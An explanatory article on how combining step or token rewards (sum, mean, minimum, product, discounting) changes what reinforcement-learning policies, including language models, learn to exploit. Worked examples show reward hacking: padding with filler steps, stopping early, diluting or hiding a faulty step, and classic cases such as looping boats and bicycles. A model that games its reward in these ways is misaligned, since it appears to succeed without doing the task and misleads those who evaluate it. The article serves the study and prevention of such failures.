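# How the way step and token rewards are combined shapes what a policy learns to exploit

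## Step rewards, token rewards and the ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function returns a number, and an update makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Researchers developed these methods for games and control problems, and since about 2019 they have also used them to train language models. In both fields, designers often score behaviour in small pieces, such as one move in a game, one line of a calculation, or one token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's output.

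Training then needs an aggregation rule, which turns the many scores into one quantity to maximise. A designer can add the scores, average them, keep only the last or keep only the lowest. With a fixed set of answers, these rules often give the same answer the top score. During training, they can lead a system to learn quite different behaviour, because the system can change the number of scores.

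### One maths problem as an episode

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a school algebra problem to illustrate how people grade a solution line by line. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a language model writes this instead:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
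3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

The mistake is in line 4, where the right-hand side should be 6x − 14.

The policy is the language model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. An action can be a token or a whole line, depending on how finely the designer cuts up the task. The episode runs from the problem to the special token that ends the answer. A reward is the number that follows an action, and the return is the combined reward from a given point to the end of the episode. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard definition:

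Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the five lines score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 (invented figures), the return from the first line is 3.4 with γ = 1 and about 2.9 with γ = 0.9. With or without discounting, the textbook return is already a sum of step rewards. According to Lambert, almost all training of language models on human preferences sets γ to 1 because the reward concerns the answer as a whole. Discounting may matter again for agents that take real steps in sequence, such as running code or browsing the web.

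A return of 3.4 could be good or bad, so training subtracts a reference level, the baseline, from it to get the advantage. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. One common baseline is the average reward of the model's other answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one reaches the correct result, 14. That answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The correct answer has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each wrong answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3.

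That 1 or 0 is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole answer, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. In the simplest algorithms, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the three correct opening lines above become less likely along with the faulty fourth. Over many samples this partly evens out, since the same opening lines also occur in answers that succeed. But if the model never solves the problem, all its answers earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The difficulty of working out which steps deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces it to the sparsity of the outcome reward, which is zero at every token except the last.

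### Where step and token scores come from

Denser scores are the obvious remedy, and the oldest kind is a handwritten rule. In CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the policy earns 1 for each time step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track. The episode ends when either condition fails. Adding the rewards makes sense here because the designer wants longer episodes, whereas a longer algebra solution is not better in itself.

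Step rewards for reasoning tasks usually come from a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on 800,000 human labels covering 75,000 solutions, then used it to pick the best of 100 answers to each question from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths. Its pick was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. This is good evidence that training on step labels makes a model better at evaluating finished answers. But the team deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the results don't show what a policy does when it is trained against a PRM.

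Human labels are expensive. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many methods that replace them with automatic checks, or use a few human labels to seed many machine-made ones. In Monte Carlo estimation, a widespread method, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. This score estimates the chance of eventual success from that point, whereas human labelers judge the step itself.

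The scale can differ too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the step reward to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Because this logarithm is never positive and a plain probability is never negative, the choice between them can determine whether extra steps help or hurt.

Token rewards usually come from comparing two language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. This gives an implicit reward for every token, based on how much more likely the trained model makes that token than a reference model does. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the reward of a whole answer as the sum of these token rewards.

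In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answer and a stronger teacher model scores each token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's, so it is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends the method for tasks that are too hard for the student. On those tasks the student still gets feedback on every token, whereas an outcome reward would give it credit only for succeeding, which it usually doesn't do.

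Dense rewards still carry risks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a PRM rewards steps for looking plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. That problem comes from the scorer, but a faulty aggregation rule can also do damage, even when every score is accurate.

### Four rules and their variants

The scores of an answer are denoted r₁ to rₙ. The table applies each rule to the faulty five-line answer above and to a correct three-line answer that scores 0.9 on each line.

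| Rule | Formula | Faulty answer, five lines | Correct answer, three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Final | rₙ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₙ) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product (variant) | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Maximum (variant) | max(r₁, …, rₙ) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum gives the wrong answer a higher score only because that answer has more lines. The maximum gives both answers the same score. The other four rules score the correct answer higher, by very different margins.

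Lightman and colleagues chose the product, which they read as the probability that every step is correct. It barely beat the minimum in their test, solving 78.2% of problems against 77.6%. They also noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36. Taking the nth root, where n is the number of steps, gives the geometric mean and removes this effect. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a designer who adds up log-probabilities is also using the product rule.

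The right rule for combining a PRM's scores depends on what the scores mean. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reported that using only the last score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human step labels and much better for those trained on automatic ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) offered an explanation. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest is reasonable if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But if the scores are Monte Carlo estimates of eventual success, they depend on one another and multiplying them makes no sense, while the last score already takes the entire solution into account.

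Papers still combine step scores in different ways. *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, uses the minimum, the last score and the average. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) takes the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that give scores on an open scale.

### Length and step boundaries are the policy's choice

The formulas treat n as given, but during training it usually isn't, because a language model ends its own answer by writing the end token and often sets the step boundaries too. In the work of Lightman and colleagues, steps were separated by line breaks that the model wrote. Pan and colleagues also define a step as a variable-length stretch of tokens, with its reward on the final token. A policy that controls both the length of the episode and its division into steps can raise its combined reward without reasoning any better,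 so the aggregation rule helps determine which behavior training rewards.

A policy can exploit the combined reward in five ways. Padding is adding useless steps or tokens because they raise the combined reward, for example by restating the problem under the sum rule. Truncation is ending early or leaving out needed work because continuing would lower the combined reward. The model above could stop after line 3 and earn a mean of 0.9 without giving an answer. Dilution is surrounding a bad step with easy good ones so that it weighs less in an average. Five harmless lines at 0.9 would raise the faulty answer's mean from 0.68 to 0.79. Splitting is dividing the same work into more scored steps. Merging is combining it into fewer, so that a weak step no longer gets its own score.

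Truncation in this sense results from the policy's behavior, unlike a length cut-off, where the token limit stops generation. Lambert recommends giving answers that hit the limit a penalty instead of a reward model score.

Accurate step scores do not prevent padding. The labelling instructions of Lightman and colleagues had a "neutral" category for steps that are correct and reasonable but do not move the solution forward, and the team counted neutral steps as positive when scoring. In an early phase of data collection, where labellers built solutions one step at a time, some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. No policy was being trained on the scores at that point, but if one had been, summing the step scores would have rewarded it for producing such runs.

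These behaviours are forms of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a measured reward and a true reward as "hackable" if one policy can do better than another on the measured reward but worse on the true one. In the table, for example, a policy that always writes the faulty five-line answer beats one that always writes the correct answer if the measure is the sum.

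Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one gives every policy the same value. This is a demanding standard because it rules out any possible hacking, whether or not a training run would find it. The proof also assumes that rewards add up over an episode, so it applies to the sum rule but not automatically to the minimum.

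### Three places where scores are combined

Published work uses the word "aggregation" for operations at three different points, and evidence about one of them does not settle the others.

When scores are combined in the reward or return, the rule for combining them determines which behaviour earns a high advantage. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares a return that adds future step scores with one that takes the lowest of them. If each score is between 0 and 1, the sum over fifty steps can reach 50, while the minimum stays between 0 and 1.

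A second combination happens in the training loss. Once the advantages are known, the algorithm computes a loss for each token and merges these losses into one number. In Lambert's example, one answer has 4 tokens and another has 7, and both have the same advantage. Standard GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, which gives each token in the short answer a gradient of 0.25 and each token in the long one 0.14. Averaging over all 11 tokens instead gives every token 0.18. The averaging method therefore determines how an answer's length affects its tokens' gradients, even when the only reward is a 1 or 0 for the final answer.

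The third place is answer selection, which involves no training. A model writes many answers, a PRM scores their steps, and a rule combines each answer's step scores into one number used to pick the best. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared rules using the same answers and scorer. Zheng deleted one step from a recorded solution, had the PRM score it again and put the edited version into a pool of 32 answers. This changed the pick more often under the product of the step scores than under their geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scorer and test set, by 9.6 percentage points on average. Such differences hardly show up in accuracy. With one of the scorers, on unedited answers to 500 competition problems, the two rules picked different solutions to 216 problems, but the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369.

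A poor rule for combining step scores does limited harm in ranking, which can only select from existing answers. In training, the policy learns to write new answers that score well under the rule. According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers who ranked answers with PRMs typically judged each answer by its lowest step score, but then trained policies on the sum of the step scores.

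## What each rule pays for: the arithmetic of one more step

The minimum and the sum reward an extra step very differently. In an invented example, a policy has written a four-step solution, and a PRM has scored the steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. The third step contains a mistake, so its low score is fair. The sum is 2.9, the mean 0.725, the final score 0.9, the minimum 0.3 and the product about 0.19. The policy can now stop or write a fifth step.

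### When a fifth step raises the reward

For many rules, a program can update a running figure with each new score. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, wrote out these updates for the sum, mean, minimum, maximum and several other rules, so that standard algorithms could maximise the combined reward. The updates also show when adding a step with score r raises that reward.

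| Rule | Value after one more step | The value rises if |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, now S | S + r | r is above 0 |
| Mean, now m over n steps | (nm + r) / (n + 1) | r is above m |
| Final, now f | r | r is above f |
| Minimum, now w | the lower of w and r | never |
| Product of probabilities, now P | P × r | never |
| Maximum, now b | the higher of b and r | r is above b |

In the example, the fifth step must score above 0 to raise the sum, above 0.725 to raise the mean, and above 0.9 to raise the final score or the maximum.

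The sum has the easiest condition to meet. A PRM that outputs probabilities hardly ever returns exactly 0, so even a second copy of the faulty step would add 0.3. The same holds for tokens. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a text of 5 tokens with one of 15, where every token has a reward of 1. The sums are 5 and 15, so the longer text scores higher only because of its length. The paper's version of the mean, which multiplies the average reward by the average length of the texts, gives both texts 10.

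Under the mean, adding a fifth step with reward r changes the combined reward by (r − m)/(n + 1), where m is the current mean and n is the current number of steps. One filler step at 0.95 raises the example from 0.725 to 0.77. Each further filler step adds less, and reaching 0.9 takes fourteen in total. The mean never reaches 0.95. The same filler would lower the mean of a solution that already averaged 0.96, so this kind of padding helps weak solutions most.

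*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for agents that operate computers, averages its step scores so that a longer run "earns no extra reward for taking more steps". The reward stays the same if the added steps match the run's current average, but it rises if they score higher.

Under the final rule, which counts only the last step's score, the value of filler depends on what the scores measure. If the PRM judges each step by itself, a tidy closing sentence scored at 0.95 raises the answer's score from 0.9 to 0.95. If the score estimates the chance of eventual success, an empty sentence should barely change it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) used only the last score from a PRM of this second type. That PRM was in effect scoring whole answers, but it still beat a model trained only on outcomes.

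Adding a step can never raise the minimum. Once step three has scored 0.3, adding a step that scores 0.3 or more doesn't lower the minimum either, so the rule neither rewards good work after the mistake nor penalises filler. The policy can raise the minimum only by repairing, removing or hiding the worst step. Deleting step three, for example, raises it to 0.8.

The product is biased against longer solutions, so adding a filler step scored 0.95 lowers it by 5%. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which evaluates reasoning about images, instead converts scores between −1 and 1 into positive numbers and takes their geometric mean. With this rule, filler can again dilute the effect of low-scoring steps. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.66, and one filler step scored 0.95 raises it to 0.71.

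With the maximum, an extra step can raise the score but never lower it, which is the reverse of the minimum. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) justifies the maximum on the grounds that one decisively good step may be all that a correct answer needs. The drawback is that the policy gets another chance at a higher score with each step it adds.

Smoothed versions of these rules can bring a length incentive back. Yang and colleagues offered a soft maximum and a soft minimum as remedies for the sum's bias towards long texts. Leaving out a scaling factor that is the same for all the texts under comparison, the soft maximum is

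β log(exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(rₙ/β)),

where β controls the smoothing. For n equal scores of r, this comes to r + β log n, which grows with length. The soft minimum replaces β with −β and comes to r − β log n, which shrinks with length. With β at 2, the texts of 5 and 15 tokens get 4.2 and 6.4 under the soft maximum, and −2.2 and −4.4 under the soft minimum. So one rule still ranks the longer text first, and the other now favours the shorter one. Averaging the exponentials inside the logarithm, instead of adding them, would remove both effects.

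### Four edits and an honest repair

The policy can also change where its solution ends and where its steps begin. The table compares four such edits with a genuine correction of step three, which raises that step's score to 0.9.

| Version | Scores | Sum | Mean | Final | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.725 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Append filler | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.95 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
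| Stop after step two | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Split the last step into three | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.783 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Merge everything into one step | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Correct step three | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Under every rule, at least one edit raises the reward without correcting the mistake. Under the sum, fixing step three raises the reward by 0.6, but adding a single filler step raises it by 0.95. Under the final rule, fixing step three adds nothing because the last score was already 0.9. Under the minimum, fixing step three earns the same reward as stopping after step two.

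Only the mean ranks the repair above all four edits, but that lead is fragile. A policy that stopped after step one would score 0.9, which is higher than the repair's score under the mean, the minimum and the product.

The effect of splitting depends on how the PRM scores the pieces. A PRM that scores correctness will tend to give each correct piece a full score, as in the table. If it divided the 0.9 equally among the three pieces, the sum would stay at 2.9 and the mean would fall to 0.48. Merging relies on a different weakness. The 0.7 assumes that a mistake lowers the score less inside a long step than in a step of its own. A stricter PRM might give the merged step 0.2, and the edit would then lower the reward under all five rules except the product, which it would barely raise.

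### Moving the zero point

Any step that scores above zero raises the sum, so the incentive depends heavily on where the designer puts the zero. Subtracting 1 from every score turns the original solution's scores into −0.1, −0.2, −0.7 and −0.1, which sum to −1.1. The version that stops after step two now sums to −0.3, the filler version to −1.15 and the split version to −1.3. The PRM still ranks the steps the same way, but the sum now rewards truncation instead of padding.

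Adding a constant c to each of n scores adds cn to the sum, so it can change the ranking of answers that differ in length. The mean, the final score and the minimum all shift by c whatever the length, so their rankings stay the same. In the example, the sum starts to favour the shorter answer once the designer subtracts more than 0.6 from each score, because 0.6 is the average score of the two steps that answer omits.

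The product rule doesn't work after such a shift, because when the scores are negative, the product's sign depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Taking logs of the probabilities turns the product into a sum, in which a step adds zero only if its probability is 1.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a constant shift in reward that changes the optimal policy. An agent on a grid receives −1 for every move until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If each move earns +1 instead, every optimal policy avoids the goal. Classic reinforcement learning calls such failures survival bias when the scores are positive and termination bias when they are negative. If all episodes have the same length, the shift adds the same amount to each and does not change which policies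 are optimal.

Subtracting a baseline does not solve the problem, because the baseline takes one number off the whole return, whereas the shift takes a number off every step. If the baseline is −0.7, the average return of the two shifted versions, the short version has an advantage of 0.4 and the original has −0.4, so the policy still learns to stop early.

A learned reward can have an arbitrary zero point that nobody chose. In a common method, people compare two equally long stretches of behaviour, and a model learns step rewards whose sums explain their choices. Adding a constant to every step reward changes both sums by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Knox and colleagues point out that the same data can therefore fit both a reward that favours long episodes and one that favours short ones. In their grid worlds with varying episode length, policies trained on such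 rewards did catastrophically badly without a workaround.

### Making idle steps worth nothing

For the sum to work, a step that achieves nothing must score exactly zero, and no constant can guarantee this for every kind of step. One solution is to reward changes in progress instead of its current level. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that inspect a series of images, store evidence and then answer a question. A checker measures progress as the weighted share of subgoals that the agent has verifiably met.

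Adding up the level of progress after every action rewards the same subgoal repeatedly. Chen and colleagues proved that this can favour an agent that never answers. Suppose the answer counts for a fifth of the task and an episode lasts 32 actions. An agent that meets every other subgoal with its first action and then waits gets a total reward of 0.8 × 32 = 25.6. An agent that makes steady progress and finishes the task with its last action gets 16.5. The gap widens as episodes get longer. If the reward is instead the change in progress, the waiting agent gets a total of 0.8 and the finishing agent gets 1.

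They also proved a more general result about rewards that depend only on progress before and after an action. Such a reward adds up to zero over any loop that returns to the same progress if and only if it is the change in some function of progress. These are called cancelling rewards here because the intermediate values cancel in the sum. In training, rewarding changes in progress instead of levels raised the share of fully completed tasks by 3.2 percentage points on a set of 500 episodes. This gain is modest compared with the gap in the constructed example, which shows what summing levels allows rather than what agents usually learn.

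If each step's reward is the change in score, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added, which brings the sum close to the final rule. If the four scores in the running example were estimates of progress, starting from 0, the changes would be 0.9, −0.1, −0.5 and 0.6, which add up to the last score, 0.9. An agent can therefore still gain by ending on a step that the scorer overrates.

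### What discounting does to padding

Discounting looks like another remedy, because it makes later steps worth less. If every step scores r, the return can never exceed

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

With r and γ both at 0.95, the ceiling is 19. Without discounting, only the length cut-off limits the total.

Discounting caps the total reward, but padding still raises it toward that cap. With γ at 0.95, the four-step solution has a discounted sum of 2.70. A filler step at the end adds 0.77, compared with 0.95 without discounting. Endless filler would bring the total to about 18.2.

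The gain from filler also depends on where the policy puts it. Let D be the discounted value of the rewards to come. Adding a step with score r before them changes the return from D to r + γD, so it raises the return if r is above (1 − γ)D. In the example, filler at the beginning adds 0.95 − 0.05 × 2.70, or about 0.81. An idle step that scores 0 lowers the return by 5% of D if D is positive, but raises it if D is negative, because the step postpones a penalty.

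*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss from an idle step a "length tax" and measures its effects. Its agents carry out tasks across several apps, and the reward for each turn is the change in the share of acceptance checks passed, with an extra 1 for success. Idle turns earn nothing under this scheme, so the agents had no incentive to pad even without discounting. Removing discounting, by raising γ from 0.95 to 1, increased the task completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

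Discounting did the most damage on tasks that needed many turns, where it gave the model an incentive to stop early. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 24.1 turns and solved 9.8% with discounting, compared with 31.2 turns and 19.4% without it.

Discounting also changes the minimum. Tang and colleagues define a version that shrinks each score according to its position before taking the lowest. With γ at 0.95, the faulty third step counts as 0.271. A good step with a score of 0.95 would count as 0.264 in position 26 and become the new minimum. So a discounted minimum of positive scores penalises long solutions even if every later step is sound.

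### Scoring errors, search and outcome rewards

The arithmetic so far uses the PRM's scores as given, but PRMs make mistakes. Lightman and colleagues show one in a problem where Alice and Bob each have a bag with balls of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution gives 1/6 instead of 1/3 because it doesn't account for Bob having two balls of the matching colour to choose from, and the PRM missed this error. None of the rules can penalise a mistake that the PRM has scored as correct.

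Errors build up more under some rules than others. Chen and colleagues calculated that if each progress figure is off by at most 0.05, the sum of 32 figures can be off by 1.6, while the sum of their differences can be off by at most 0.1. By the same reasoning, the mean, the final score and the minimum can each be off by at most 0.05, although random noise tends to lower the minimum as steps accumulate.

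How filler is scored is partly a design choice. Lightman and colleagues also tried counting neutral steps as negative when picking the best of 1,860 answers. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points when step scores were multiplied and rose by 0.2 when the minimum was used, so marking filler down had little effect on ranking. If step scores were summed, it would reduce the reward for padding but not remove it, because even a low probability adds to the total.

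Training also can't reinforce an edit that would raise the reward until the policy happens to try it. Differences in length appear all the time. Among groups of successful attempts at the same task, Ma and colleagues found that discounting gave the shortest attempt the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups, compared with 5% to 16% without discounting. Ordinary variation between attempts is therefore enough for a policy trained with discounting to learn to favour shorter ones. A policy that has learned to write line by line probably packs a whole solution into one line less often.

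Many designs also add an outcome reward to the step rewards. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, a bonus of more than 1 for a correct answer puts every correct answer above every wrong one under the mean, the final rule or the minimum. Under the sum, the bonus would have to exceed the largest total step score a wrong answer could receive. Two filler steps scored at 0.95 each add 1.9 to the sum, which is more than a bonus of 1 for a correct answer.

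*SOLAR-RL* (2026), a method for agents that click, scroll and type, adds three terms: the mean step score, the length of the run divided by the length of an expert's run, and 1 for success. The length term is meant to encourage complete runs, but it also lowers the score an extra step needs to raise the total. For a four-step run with a mean of 0.725 and an expert run of ten steps, a fifth step raises the total under the formula if it scores above 0.225, even if it brings success no closer.

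Ma and colleagues' scheme keeps every success above every failure. Its progress rewards cancel, so they add at most 0.5 to any attempt, and a successful attempt always earns the full 0.5 plus 1 for success. But when every attempt at a task fails, all receive the same outcome reward, so the step rewards alone determine which attempts the update favours. In their training runs, measured progress differed between attempts in 54.9% of these all-failure groups for the 4-billion-parameter model and 38.6% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

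## Summed rewards in classic reinforcement learning: loops, stalling and early exit

An early case of padding dates from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the target but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their explanation that the reward function was rewarding this behaviour.

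On each lap, the bicycle earned reward for the half of the circle that brought it closer to the target and received no penalty for the other half. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, a lap with a radius of 50 metres earned as much as riding 100 metres straight towards the target, so ten laps earned as much as the whole trip.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions earns −1, and the move into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move between positions in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 and returns the rider to the same position. Without discounting, the rider can always increase its total reward by repeating this loop once more before finishing.

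### Touching the ball, hitting the targets

Rewards for useful habits can cause the same trouble as rewards for progress. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot soccer player whose designer adds a reward for getting the ball, because possession helps it score. The rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for a goal. If a goal earned 1 and a touch 0.01 (invented figures), 101 touches would earn more than a goal.

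The slides also describe a stalling version of the bicycle problem. The designer adds a reward for staying balanced, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep circling safely. A smaller balancing reward might fix this, but the right size is hard to find in practice. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that Klassen's slides present, traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to rewards that lack a particular mathematical form.

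The best-known loop comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the route and are not directly rewarded for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the team had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

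These case reports show that summed rewards can produce loops, but not how often they do. Imitation learning offers more systematic evidence because researchers can change the sign of the reward while keeping the rest of the task the same.

### Learned rewards that never change sign

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. The policy's reward increases with D, and is usually either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive.

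Both formulas implicitly assign a reward of 0 to everything after the episode ends. The positive formula therefore creates survival bias, where the policy stays too long, and the negative one creates termination bias, where it leaves by the quickest exit.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two positions and a goal. The expert moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal. A looping policy moves to the second position, returns to the first once, and then repeats the expert's two moves. The move from the first position to the second makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the policy's, so its D is 1/2. The move into the goal makes up half of the expert's actions but a quarter of the policy's, so its D is 2/3. The move back never appears in the demonstrations, and its reward is 0.

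Under the positive formula, with logarithms to base 10, the opening move earns about 0.30 and the move into the goal about 0.48. With γ = 0.99, the loop has a return of 1.06 and the expert's path 0.77. For the expert's path to have the higher return, the move into the goal would have to earn about 50 times as much as the opening move.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how strong discounting must be to prevent such loops. They assumed a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward, here 1, for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An expert path of two steps then earns 1 + γ. A policy that takes the first step and then alternates between a wrong move and a correct one earns a reward every other step:

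1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

Looping is at least as good as finishing if

1/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1 + γ.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ² gives

1 ≥ 1 + γ − γ² − γ³,

and this simplifies to γ + γ² ≥ 1. The condition holds once γ reaches (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

The threshold is the same for longer expert paths, because both policies share the opening steps, which cancel out in the comparison. It also applies to a policy that makes a single detour and then finishes, which earns 1 + γ² + γ³. With γ at 0.5, the expert's path earns 1.5 and endless looping earns 1.33. With γ at 0.99, a standard value, the expert's path earns 1.99 and endless looping earns 50.3. Discounting strongly enough to prevent the loop would make a reward ten steps away count for less than 1% of its value, which is too little for most tasks. Maximising the long-run average reward per step would still favour the loop, which averages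 1/2, over a finished episode followed by zeros, which averages 0.

Kostrikov and colleagues also saw survival bias when they trained a simulated robot arm to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or to push one block against another. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the gripper in virtual reality. With the positive reward, the policy failed completely to recover the expert's behaviour, even with 600 demonstrations.

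The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose, so surviving is most of the task. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave every step the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the policy still scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly on the expert's recorded actions.

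### Scoring the end of the episode

The repair that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed replaces the implicit 0 with a learned reward. At the end of an episode the agent enters an absorbing state, a state it can never leave, and the discriminator judges this state like any other. If the absorbing state earns e per step, ending the episode adds

γe/(1 − γ)

to the return of the last step. Suppose e is 1 in the two-step example. The expert's path then earns 1 at every step for ever, or 100 in total with γ at 0.99, which is about twice what the loop earns. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

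Jena and colleagues objected that the absorbing state makes all endings look the same. With γ at 0.99, the absorbing state's reward counts 99 times in the return, so a policy can get much of its return by ending the episode in any way. They tested this in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode even if the agent has skipped the red one. In DistShift, touching lava ends it.

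Their alternative was a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. With rewards of 1 and −1 in the two-step example, the loop earns

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ),

which is less than 1, and a wrong exit at the second step earns 1 − γ. Both fall short of the expert's 1 + γ at any discount factor above 0. The table gives the share of episodes in which the trained policies succeeded.

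| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The policies with positive rewards ran to the time limit in all five worlds. A constant negative reward was enough to solve Empty, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the losses. In GoToDoor, the agent with this reward went to the nearest door, which is sometimes the red one.

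Each figure comes from 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs, so the neutral reward's lead over the negative one in GoToDoor is about two episodes. Its lead over the absorbing-state repair there is far larger, but Jena and colleagues built their own version of that method, which learned only from the current policy's behaviour, while the original learned from stored experience.

Because the bias depends on the sign of the reward, two programs meant to implement the same algorithm can fail in opposite ways. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests for these failures. Both have three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states or go to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of 1, so the agent should stay as long as it can. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives a reward of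 −1, so the agent should leave as soon as it can.

They ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. On a benchmark where long episodes are good, the first two would have appeared to imitate the expert well for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.

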